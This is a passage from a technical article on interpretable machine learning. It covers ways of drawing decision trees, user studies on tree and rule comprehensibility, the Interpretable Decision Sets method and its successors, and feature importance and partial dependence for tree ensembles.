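An icicle plot replaces the boxes and lines with rows of bars. The top bar spans the full width and stands for all 100 patients. The second row has a bar for the younger patients, with 60% of the width, and one for the older patients, with 40%. The third row has two bars under the older group, each with 20% of the width, and nothing under the younger group.

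A treemap divides a single square into rectangles, one for each leaf. A vertical line separates the younger patients, who take up 60% of the area, from the older ones, and a horizontal line cuts the older part into two equal rectangles. The questions appear only as borders.

| Drawing | Position | Width or area | Colour | Question it answers fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node-link diagram | Height gives the order of the questions, lines connect answers to the next step | No meaning in the basic version | Predicted class | Why did this patient get this prediction? |
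| Icicle plot | Each row is one level, and a group lies under the group it came from | Width gives the number of patients | Share of ill patients | How many patients does each question affect? |
| Treemap | Neighbouring rectangles share a branch | Area gives the number of patients | Share of ill patients | Which final groups are large, and where is illness common? |

The last column is a judgement based on the geometry, not on timed tests. Each drawing also has a typical weakness. A basic node-link diagram gives a leaf with 3 patients as much space as a leaf with 60. In an icicle plot, the bars for small groups are too thin to label, and in a treemap of a deep tree, the order of the questions is hard to work out. Colouring leaves only by predicted class can mislead readers in all three. The older non-smokers, 40% of whom are ill, would look as healthy as the younger patients.

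### Adding the data to the diagram

Richer displays keep the node-link layout and draw the data into it. For example, *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on displaying rule lists, describes BaobabView as a node-link data-flow diagram, which shows cases flowing along the branches. In the patient tree, the band to the younger group would be one and a half times as wide as the band to the older group. With a colour for each diagnosis, a reader could see that 24 of the 30 ill patients go to the older branch and 16 of those continue to the leaf for smokers.

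The library dtreeviz draws the distribution of the feature at each split. For the first question, this would be a chart of the patients' ages by diagnosis, with a mark at 50. The chart shows how the ages are spread around the cut-off, which the text "Aged 50 or over?" leaves out. If nobody in the data is between 45 and 55, any cut-off in that gap produces the same two groups, so 50 has no special meaning. If 15 patients are between 48 and 52, a slightly different cut-off would send some of them down the other branch. These charts take up more space than text, so fewer levels of the tree fit on a page.

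### Large trees and repeated questions

A full decision tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. A node-link diagram that gave each leaf 2 centimetres would be about 20 metres wide at the bottom row. An icicle plot of the same tree on a screen 1,920 pixels wide would give each leaf less than 2 pixels on average. Much of this detail would also be unreliable if the tree were trained on 10,000 patients, because the average leaf would contain fewer than ten of them.

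Some trees are large only because they repeat the same tests. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a job and savings, or a guarantor and collateral. A tree that starts with the job must test for the guarantor and the collateral in two places, once for applicants without a job and once for those with a job but no savings. It needs six tests for a rule with four conditions. Mues, Baesens and colleagues count this repetition among the main drawbacks of decision trees, since experts may be unable to check the resulting classifier. They discuss decision diagrams as an alternative, where several branches can lead to the same node. The loan rule then needs only four tests, but a reader can no longer tell from a node alone which path an applicant took to reach it.

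### Why the top split can change

A small change in the data can replace the question at the top of a tree, which readers naturally take to be the most important one. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients have high blood pressure, 23 of them ill, and the other 60 have normal blood pressure, 7 of them ill. Splitting on blood pressure would lower the impurity from 0.42 to 0.319, but splitting on age lowers it to 0.300, so the tree splits on age first. Without two of the older, ill patients with normal blood pressure, the age split leaves an impurity of 0.299 and the blood pressure split 0.293, so blood pressure moves to the top. All later splits can change as well, because the algorithm searches within different groups.

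The original tree diagram does not show this competition. Blood pressure does not appear in it, so a reader could easily conclude that blood pressure is unrelated to the illness.

### Displaying many equally good trees

Even on the same data, very different trees can predict almost equally well. A set of nearly optimal models is called a Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds the complete set for sparse trees, which use few features. The algorithm works with yes-or-no features and penalises larger trees. The analyst chooses how much worse than the best tree a tree may be, for example by allowing a loss up to 5% higher than the best tree's. The number of trees in the set depends on the data and these settings. The paper reports only one tree for a data set of votes in the US Congress, but other sets contain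 thousands.

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool that displays the entire set of thousands of trees in a sunburst chart, which resembles an icicle plot bent into a circle. The innermost ring contains the first question of each tree, and each further ring contains the questions that follow. Hue shows the feature in the question, and brightness shows the range of values. The size of a sector shows the number of trees that continue from it, not the number of cases. Each path ends in a grey sector that opens the node-link diagram of one tree, which can also scale each node to its share of the training data.

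Wang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on trees that use the COMPAS data to predict which defendants will reoffend within two years. The set has 1,365 trees with 5,384 paths, so the average tree appears in about four places on the chart. More than half of the trees split first on the number of prior crimes, and all of them use this feature somewhere. A search for trees that use neither age nor sex returns 33. In a second example, about the acceptability of cars, 911 trees are evenly divided between those that split first on passenger capacity and those that split first on safety. An analyst who trained only one tree would see one of these features at the top and might wrongly conclude that it is more important than the other.

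The chart can therefore show what a single diagram cannot, for instance that trees of this kind need prior crimes to reach their accuracy but do not need age or sex. Sector size is a less reliable guide to a feature's importance, because an analyst who turns a feature into five yes-or-no questions instead of two creates more variants of the same tree, and each variant counts separately. A tree without age and sex can still treat age groups differently, because older defendants have had more time to accumulate prior crimes.

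Wang and colleagues support the tool with hypothetical scenarios instead of a user study, so it is unclear whether people choose better trees with it. The prototype also cannot handle more than two classes, many features or many levels. The limits on features and levels matter less for sparse trees, which are small by design.

### Trees compared with tables and lists

A tree is only one way of writing down its rules. A decision table gives each leaf of the patient tree a row:

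| Age | Smoker | Ill patients | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Yes or no | 6 of 60 | Healthy |
| 50 or over | Yes | 16 of 20 | Ill |
| 50 or over | No | 8 of 20 | Healthy |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which test a weighted combination of features against a threshold. According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent. Participants did significantly better with tables than with the other formats in accuracy, speed and confidence in their answers,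 and they voted tables the easiest to use.

This may be because a table keeps each feature in one column, whereas a tree can test it at different places on different branches. But the experiment used only two-class models, and experienced readers might do better with trees than these students did.

Other experiments reached different results. In *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992), participants worked through investment strategies, and trees supported their decisions better than tables, according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), which reviews this research. The review also describes a similar study in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when readers had to find specific conditions. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models from three tree algorithms and three rule algorithms and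 found the trees more comprehensible. Opinions about comprehensibility are weaker evidence than correct answers, but the experiments that set tasks also disagree with each other. The best format probably depends on the reader's task.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a decision tree, a decision list (an ordered series of if-then rules) and a neural network as decision aids in a small user study. Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network for usability and interpretability, and completed five prompts significantly faster with them.

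Preferences also vary between professions. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four rule formats for financial decisions, none of them a tree. With every format, participants correctly identified the effect of a condition in 92% to 100% of answers. Respondents from finance and risk management preferred a directional rule in 57% of assessments and point-based formats in 29%. Among AI researchers, the shares were 18% and 72%. When basic comprehension is this high, a designer may learn more by asking the intended readers which format they prefer than by looking for the best format in general.

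### What makes a tree hard to read

Piltaver and colleagues examined which properties of a tree slow readers down. Of the 69 people who started their online survey, 52 completed it: 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The 98 questions were about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, so no one needed special knowledge. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and a depth of 2 to 7.

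Respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time and took about 18 seconds on average. They were right 87.7% of the time when asked which of an animal's features would have to change to put it in another class. The hardest task was finding an unusual property within a class, such as birds that cannot fly. Only 72.8% of these answers were correct (89% for experts and 64% for students). Following a single case through a tree is thus much easier than learning something new from the whole diagram, even when the tree has at most 11 leaves.

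The depth of the deepest leaf that a reader needs to answer the question had the strongest influence. When respondents classified animals, going one step deeper significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16, but did not affect correctness. The number of leaves mattered less, and only for harder questions.

For entire trees, the number of leaves best predicted the average difficulty rating, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches per question. These figures come from only 11 trees, all of modest size, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to large ones.

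They recommend placing common cases near the top, where readers need few questions to reach a leaf. The patient tree does this, because its 60 younger patients need one question and its 40 older patients need two, an average of 1.4. If the younger patients needed two questions and the older ones needed one, the average would be 1.6. An algorithm could use this average to choose between trees of equal accuracy and size.

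Survey respondents also compared pairs of drawings, rating the difference from 0 (no difference) to 3 ("much more comprehensible"). On average, they rated the diagram style of Orange, a data-mining program, 2.31 points above plain text and 1.1 points above the sparser diagrams of Weka, another program. They rated meaningful names for features and classes 1.54 points above meaningless ones. Placing the shallower branches on the left scored only 0.56 points above a random arrangement, and almost half of the respondents saw no difference. Orange's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because respondents had already answered dozens of questions with diagrams in that style.

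## Interpretable decision sets: unordered if-then rules

Every path through a decision tree is an if-then rule, and the rules of one tree never overlap, because each case ends in exactly one leaf. An algorithm can also learn rules without growing a tree, either as a decision list, where each rule applies only if no earlier rule matched, or as a decision set, where each rule applies independently of the others.

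### One diagnosis problem, two formats

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) shows a decision list and a decision set learned from the same medical records. The list's first rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. The second predicts depression for people at risk of depression, and the third predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2 (evidently a rescaled value). Three more rules follow, and the list predicts diabetes for everyone who matches none of the six.

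The third rule appears to have two conditions, but it applies only to patients who did not match the first two rules. It therefore covers people aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2 who are not at risk of depression and are not smokers with a respiratory illness. The sixth rule applies only to patients who match none of the first five, so classes that first appear far down a list are hard to describe.

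The decision set has seven rules: two for lung cancer, two for depression and three for diabetes. One rule predicts lung cancer for the same smokers as before, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. A reader can consider the rules in any order.

But a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 satisfies both of these rules, and they predict different diseases. In a list, the first matching rule would decide. A decision set needs a tie-breaking method, and it also needs a default class for patients who satisfy no rule. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class as the default and broke ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. This score combines precision (the share of the cases covered by a rule that belong to its class) and recall (the share of the class that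 the rule covers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Other choices are possible. In fraud detection, for instance, the rarest class may be a better default.

The default class or the tie-break decided 14% to 22% of predictions, depending on the data set. A reader can't work out these predictions from the rules alone, so a picture of a decision set is incomplete without the default class and the F1 scores.

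### The overlap of two rules

Take 20 invented patients, 8 with lung cancer and 12 with diabetes, and two rules:

- Rule 1: if the patient smokes and is 50 or over, then lung cancer.
- Rule 2: if the patient's BMI is 30 or more, then diabetes.

| Rules that apply | Patients | Lung cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rule 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only rule 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 9 | 3 | 6 |

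Rule 1 covers 6 patients and classifies 5 correctly, so its precision is 5/6, its recall is 5/8 and its F1 score is 0.71. Rule 2 covers 7 patients and correctly classifies 6 of the 12 with diabetes, so its F1 score is 0.63. The 2 patients covered by both rules receive the prediction of Rule 1, lung cancer, because its F1 score is higher. This is wrong for one of them. The 9 patients that neither rule covers receive the default prediction, diabetes, which is wrong for 3.

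Adding "and has a BMI below 30" to rule 1 would remove the overlap, but it would make the rule longer and leave one lung cancer patient without a correct rule. A learning algorithm has to weigh these effects against each other.

### Seven terms in one score

The algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues starts by collecting candidate conditions. Apriori, a standard data-mining algorithm, finds all combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the cases. The learner then pairs each combination with each class, so 100 combinations and six diseases give 600 candidate rules. From these it selects the set R with the highest score

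λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R),

where the weights λ set the importance of each term. In the table, N is the number of cases, S the number of combinations and L the length of the longest one.

| Term | Definition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | S − number of rules | Few rules |
| f₂ | L × S − total number of conditions | Short rules |
| f₃ | N × S² − total overlap between rules for the same class | Little repetition |
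| f₄ | N × S² − total overlap between rules for different classes | Few conflicts |
| f₅ | Number of classes with at least one rule | A description of every class |
| f₆ | N × S − number of wrongly covered cases, summed over the rules | Precision |
| f₇ | Number of cases that at least one rule covers correctly | Recall |

In the example, the extra condition in rule 1 would raise f₄ by 2 and f₆ by 1, and lower f₂ and f₇ by 1 each. Whether it raises the total depends on the weights.

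Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights using 5% of the data. They looked for the best predictions among sets that had at most 15 rules, averaged at most 10 conditions per rule, included a rule for every class, had an overlap of at most 0.10 and left at most 15% of cases without a rule.

### Searching for a good set

The 600 candidates have 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to check. The search relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. Adding a rule to a set changes the score at least as favourably as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. If a new rule correctly covers 40 patients, f₇ rises by 40 when no other rule covers them correctly, but only by 15 when existing rules already cover 25 of them correctly. The new rule can also overlap with more rules in a larger set. The score is not monotone, so adding a rule can lower it.

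Maximising such a score exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known. Lakkaraju and colleagues use an approximate method called smooth local search. It keeps a working set A, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw random rule sets in which each member of A appears with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3.
2. For each candidate, estimate how much the average score changes if the random sets include it instead of leaving it out.
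3. Add a candidate with a clearly positive effect to A, or, if there is none, remove a member with a clearly negative effect. Stop when neither exists.

The algorithm then draws one more random set in the same way and returns it. A second run returns all candidates outside A, and the learner keeps the higher-scoring result. The expected score of this result is at least about 2/5 of the maximum. Since the random set contains at least a third of the candidates on average, it will be small only if the list of candidates is short.

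The 2/5 guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the score includes the large constants in the table. With 1,000 patients, 100 combinations and equal weights, a set with no rules gets 20 million points from f₃ and f₄ alone. Rules can add at most 1,000 points through f₇ and one point per class through f₅, so the empty set, which predicts the default for everyone, reaches more than 99.99% of the maximum. Very large weights on f₅ and f₇ would change this, but the guarantee would still apply only to the score, not to the accuracy of the predictions.

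### Accuracy and size on three data sets

The experiments covered 86,152 defendants released on bail, 21,713 school students and 150,743 patients with one of six diseases. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a model that ranks every member of a class above every non-member. They compared their method with others, including Bayesian decision lists, which favour short lists; CBA, which builds a list of rules selected for accuracy; and CN2, an older method for learning rule sets.

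| Method | AUC, bail | AUC, school | AUC, medical | Rules, medical | Average length, medical | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 6 of 6 |
| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 | 11 | 8.46 | 4 of 6 |
| CBA | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 | 32 | 8.60 | 6 of 6 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 | 38 | 9.78 | 6 of 6 |
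| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 | | | |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 | | | |
| Boosted trees, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 | | | |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 | | | |

Decision sets were more accurate than Bayesian decision lists and logistic regression on all three data sets, but trailed random forests by 1.1, 2.0 and 2.7 points. No method did well on the medical data, so the 12-rule decision set there is a rather weak predictor, even if a reader fully understands it.

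The average rule lengths are harder to compare. For a decision list, Lakkaraju and colleagues add the lengths of all earlier rules to each rule's own length. They do this because a list rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, so a reader has to check the earlier conditions too. This makes sense if the reader wants to know exactly when a rule applies, but it builds the expected disadvantage of lists into the measure. If the 11 rules of the Bayesian list were equally long, the average of 8.46 would mean only 1.4 printed conditions per rule, fewer than in the decision set.

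The figure for CBA is inconsistent with this definition. The table gives 8.60, but a list of 32 rules with one condition each would already average 16.5. The comparison with CN2 avoids this problem because both methods produce unordered sets. It clearly favours the new method, which uses 12 rules instead of 38 and about a third as many conditions per rule. However, CN2 had a limit of 10 conditions and no comparable search for settings that keep the rules short.

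The paper defines overlap as the share of patients covered by both rules in a pair, averaged over all pairs. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so the reported overlap of 0.09 would put each patient in nearly six overlaps on average. That does not fit with a default or tie-break in at most 22% of cases. The number makes more sense as the share of patients to whom several rules apply, because no rule applies to another 13%, and 9% and 13% add up to 22%.

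### The price of short rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues then removed terms from the score and learned the medical decision set again.

| Terms removed | AUC | Overlap | Share without a rule | Average length | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 |
| Precision (f₆) | 51.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 12 |
| Recall (f₇) | 53.38 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.18 | 11 |
| Overlap (f₃, f₄) | 61.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 11 |
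| Few and short rules (f₁, f₂) | 63.64 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6.88 | 14 |
| Every class (f₅) | 59.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 10 |

Predictions were little better than guessing when either the precision or the recall term was removed. Without the class term, the set had no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. The overlap terms did not reduce accuracy here, but the terms favoring few and short rules reduced it by 2.45 points, most of the gap between the decision set and the random forest. Removing those terms more than doubled the average rule length.

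### The study of 47 students

To test whether people understand decision sets better than decision lists, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the decision set or the Bayesian decision list for the medical data. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether given facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a disease. For two further questions, they wrote a description of all patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators graded the descriptions independently, and the analysis excluded any they disagreed on.

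| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| | Mean time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| | Mean length | 31 words | 121 words |
| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| | Mean time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

In their introduction, Lakkaraju and colleagues say people were "three times more accurate" at describing classes with decision sets than with decision lists, but the accuracy with sets (81%) was nearly five times the accuracy with lists (17%). The average times and lengths for descriptions include only correct answers, so if the students were split evenly, both averages for lists come from about eight descriptions.

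The errors support the idea that "else" causes the trouble. Students with the list often forgot that a rule applies only if all earlier rules fail, or described one disease by the absence of another. With both formats, some students described only one of several rules for a disease.

Still, the large difference in descriptions does not show that sets are easier for every purpose. To describe a disease from a list, a student has to write out what all the earlier rules exclude, and the study had no task that suits lists, such as finding the prediction for one fully described patient. The questions about certainty also did not test a weakness of sets. A patient who meets the first rule of a list always gets that rule's label, but one who meets a rule in a decision set may get a different label if a second rule also applies and is chosen to break the tie.

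The study used only one comparison method and one data set, and the two models differed in content as well as format, since the list had no rules for two of the diseases. The students also knew logical "and", "or" and if-then-else structures from their training. People without this training might struggle even more with lists, or might also misread sets, for example by overlooking a condition.

### Reimplementation and later rule learners

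Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that their method handles hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr (2019) could not confirm this. Their Python version of the algorithm was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original paper's code, mainly because it stores the overlaps instead of recomputing them. It took about 4 seconds with 35 candidate rules. The original data sets are not public, and on public ones of similar size the computation was too demanding for both programs.

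Filip and Kliegr also found that repeated runs of smooth local search can return quite different rule sets, an instability much like that of the top split in a decision tree. The released code also offers a deterministic search, which avoids this random variation. Both programs gave the same result on the Titanic data when they used it. Filip and Kliegr add that the seven weights will be hard for users to set by hand because the terms have very different scales.

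Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, simplify the problem by learning rules for one class only, in the form "if (A and B) or C, then yes". Overlapping rules cannot conflict, because they all predict the same class. Users specify the desired number and length of rules through prior probabilities.

In *Diverse Rule Sets*, Zhang and Gionis (2020) still handle several classes but replace the seven terms with two, the quality of the rules and the distance between them. The distance between two rules is 1 minus a fraction, the number of cases both rules cover divided by the number at least one covers. For the two invented rules above, it is 1 − 2/11 = 0.82. The user sets a maximum number of rules and one weight. Zhang and Gionis criticise the earlier reliance on frequent conditions, since a combination can be common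 without distinguishing between classes. Their algorithm instead samples candidate rules that cover many cases of one class and few cases that earlier rules already cover. The chosen set is guaranteed to score at least half as much as the best set that could be built from the sampled candidates. They also note that newer algorithms can guarantee half of the maximum for the original seven-term score.

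### Decision sets as surrogates

A decision set can also serve as a surrogate for a black-box model. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) presents BETA, a method that does this with two levels of rules. An outer condition selects a group, such as men under 50, and the inner rules describe how the model classifies its members. One inner rule for this group predicts "healthy" for people with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy.

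BETA's score has five terms, which reward agreement with the black box, coverage, few conditions, little overlap between rules, and outer and inner conditions that use different features. BETA also sets fixed limits on the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. The search is guaranteed to find a rule set that scores at least about a fifth of the maximum.

In a test on records of about 33,000 people, BETA imitated a five-layer neural network that predicted depression. With an average of ten conditions per rule, it agreed with the network in about 85% of cases, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20 conditions. Ten conditions per rule is still three times the average of the medical decision set.

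In a user study, 33 people each answered five questions about the network's behaviour. They got 94.5% right with BETA (160 seconds per question), 89.2% with an ordinary decision set (231 seconds) and 83.7% with a Bayesian decision list (369 seconds). The ordinary set was again better than the list, but by a much smaller margin than in the students' descriptions.

Users can also choose the features for the outer conditions. If a doctor chooses exercise and smoking, the algorithm considers only these features for the outer conditions and gives separate rules for each combination of the two. Another 11 people, who saw explanations organized by the features relevant to each question, answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, taking 78 seconds per question. The researchers had matched the features to the questions beforehand, so the result does not show whether users would choose useful features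 themselves.

MUSE, the successor to BETA, uses the same two-level rules and five terms but puts more emphasis on this choice of features (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*). In its comparison on the depression data, agreement is about 80% at ten conditions per rule. The accuracy and time figures from the user study are identical to those for BETA, so they should not count as a second confirmation. In a new survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to the local linear explanations of LIME for questions about whole groups of patients. However, LIME was at a disadvantage for such questions because it does not specify which patients each of its explanations applies to.

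### Rules in a grid

A decision set also fits into a grid like the decision table for trees, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Three rules from the medical decision set would look like this:

| Age | Smoker | Respiratory illness | BMI | Insurance | Blood pressure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 50 | Yes | Yes | | | | Lung cancer |
| ≥ 60 | Yes | | ≥ 0.2 | | | Diabetes |
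| | | | ≥ 0.3 | None | ≥ 0.2 | Depression |

A reader can see immediately that the first two rules can both apply to the same person, because their smoking conditions match and their age ranges overlap.

*RuleMatrix* uses such a grid for an ordered list of rules that acts as a surrogate for a black-box classifier. The software learns the list from artificial cases, which it draws from an estimate of the training data's distribution. Each filled cell shows a small histogram of the feature, with a grey box over the range that satisfies the condition. A coloured number at the end of the row gives the predicted class and its probability.

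To the left of the grid, a vertical band represents the cases that no rule has caught yet. At each rule, a branch leaves the band, and the branch's width shows how many cases the rule catches. This reminds the reader that the order of the rules matters. To the right of the grid, one display shows each rule's fidelity, and another shows how often the black box is wrong. A decision set has no rule order, so its grid would need a mark for cases where several rules apply.

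The lists agreed with neural networks and support vector machines in about 87% to 98% of test cases across seven data sets. Drawing more artificial cases raised the agreement but made the lists much longer. In a study with nine participants, each question received at least 16 correct answers out of 18. All the errors on one task came from misreading the text in the answer options, such as reading 29 < x as x < 29. This suggests that people read ranges more easily from pictures than from text, but the study did not compare the grid with a text version of the rules.

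Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, made this comparison with 338 people recruited online. Everyone saw the same 18 rules about eight features, either as ordinary text or in one of three grids whose cells contained text, graphics or both. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers replaced feature names such as age with mineral names because participants in a pilot study had guessed the answers from general knowledge.

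For the first type of question, readers had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a given value, such as high calcium. They took over 40 seconds on average with the text, and all three grids saved 18 to 19 seconds. For the second type, they had to find the most common value among the rules for one prediction, and the grids saved 7 seconds with text in the cells and 11 with graphics. Accuracy hardly changed. Because the rules were identical, the time savings come from the layout, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between decision sets and lists. However, readers only had to count rules or values, and never had to work out the model's prediction when several rules apply to the same person. *RuleExplorer* (2024) has since extended the grid to rules from tree ensembles.

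## Ensembles: curves of average behaviour

Most tree ensembles come from bagging or boosting. Bagging trains each tree on its own random sample of the data. Each sample is as large as the data set, but every case is put back after it is drawn, so the sample repeats some cases and misses about 37% of them. *ShadowVIMP* describes how forests use these left-out cases to estimate their prediction error. A random forest also limits each split to a random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike. This helps because a forest's error depends on both the strength of its trees and the correlation between them, as *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) explains. Boosting trains each new tree on the error left by the earlier ones. If they predict a rent of 930 for a flat that costs 1,000, the next tree learns from the remaining 70. The ensemble then adds only a fraction of that tree's output,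 such as a tenth. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) extended this procedure to many measures of error.

No single tree represents an ensemble well. The trees in a forest differ by design, often starting with the first question, and the later trees in a boosted ensemble contain only corrections to the earlier ones. But the ensemble's output is easy to compute, so analysts usually show how it depends on each feature, using one bar or curve per feature.

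### Importance bars

Impurity-based importance adds up how much the splits on a feature lowered the impurity during training. In the patient tree from the section on decision trees, the split on age lowered the impurity of the whole group by 0.12. The split on smoking lowered the impurity by 0.08 among the 40 older patients, who make up 40% of the group, so it counts as 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. Blood pressure gets 0 because this tree never uses it. In an ensemble, the software averages the importance over all trees, so blood pressure would get a bar if other trees use it.

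Friedman takes the square root of this average and sets the longest bar to 100. Smoking would then have a bar of 52, compared with 27 without the square root, so readers should not rely on the exact proportions. The order was reliable in a small simulation by Friedman, where the bars correctly ranked ten features with true weights of sizes 1 to 10 in all ten data sets. This was an easy test, since the features were uncorrelated and had the same variance.

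Impurity-based importance favours features with many values. A yes-or-no feature allows one split, a numerical feature with 100 values allows 99, and a feature with 10 unordered categories allows 511. The algorithm keeps the best split, and the best of 511 useless splits will usually look better than a single useless one. Even a random patient number can therefore get a long bar. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) concluded that these measures are unreliable when features differ in their scale or number of categories. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a correction that removes the preference for many categories and is almost as fast as the standard calculation.

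Permutation importance avoids this particular bias, according to *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data*. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, which cuts its connection to the outcome, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature j = score on the original data − score after shuffling feature j

The patient tree classifies 82 of 100 patients correctly. Suppose half of the patients in each age group smoke, including 3 of the 6 younger patients who are ill. Shuffling the smoking column then lowers the accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, to 74%, and shuffling age lowers it by about 17, to about 65%. These drops are the importances of the two features. Analysts usually compute importances on data not used to train the model, because a feature that helped the model overfit its training data would otherwise look useful.

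Each shuffle gives a slightly different result, so charts often include error bars. *E-INSPIRE* (2026), an astronomy paper on finding relic galaxies, shuffles each feature 30 times and shows the standard deviation. These error bars reflect only the randomness of the shuffling, but a different model might predict just as well with other features, as with the sets of equally good trees described earlier. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) therefore proposes reporting model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance across all well-performing models of a chosen type.

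### Importance and correlated features

Suppose a forest predicts children's reading skills from age and shoe size, and only age matters. Because older children have larger feet, some trees will split on shoe size when the random subset of features for a split does not include age. Shuffling shoe size then gives some young children large shoe sizes, which makes the predictions worse, so shoe size looks important. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, attribute the higher importance of correlated features to both the choice of splits and the shuffling. They propose shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the features it is correlated with. If shoe size were shuffled only among children of the same age, it would have almost no importance.

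Whether the larger value is wrong depends on the purpose. The forest does use shoe size, and the unrestricted measure reflects this. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that a high score for correlated features can be useful in genetics, where markers near the relevant variant help researchers locate it. The same simulations showed no bias in the unrestricted measure when no feature was related to the outcome.

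The six-year-olds with adult feet are a more serious problem because no training case resembles them, so the forest's predictions for them are largely arbitrary. Such extrapolation does little harm with linear models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that with squared error and a least-squares fit, a feature's expected importance is twice its squared weight times its variance. Flexible models have no such formula. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues consider unrestricted shuffling flawed because it forces extrapolation, and they propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate it. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for detecting scores that extrapolation has distorted.

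Restricted shuffling can give a low score to a feature the model relies on heavily if that feature has a close substitute. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that restricted and unrestricted measures often differ drastically for highly correlated features and that both have serious shortcomings. Impurity-based bars can also mislead. In an example in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), where some features were more strongly correlated than others, these bars ranked pure noise above the real signals.

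### Partial dependence

A bar gives the size of an effect but not its direction or shape. Friedman's partial dependence plot shows both as a curve of the average prediction. To compute it for one feature:

1. Choose a value v, such as an age of 40.
2. Set the feature to v in every case and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on all these altered cases and average the outputs.
4. Repeat this for other values of v and connect the points.

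In symbols, with f for the model and zᵢ for the other features of case i,

PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, z₁) + … + f(v, zₙ)].

The machine monitor in the first section is an example with two points, an alarm rate of 60% with all machines set to cold and 40% with all set to hot. For a model without interactions, the partial dependence curve is the feature's shape curve, moved up or down by a constant.

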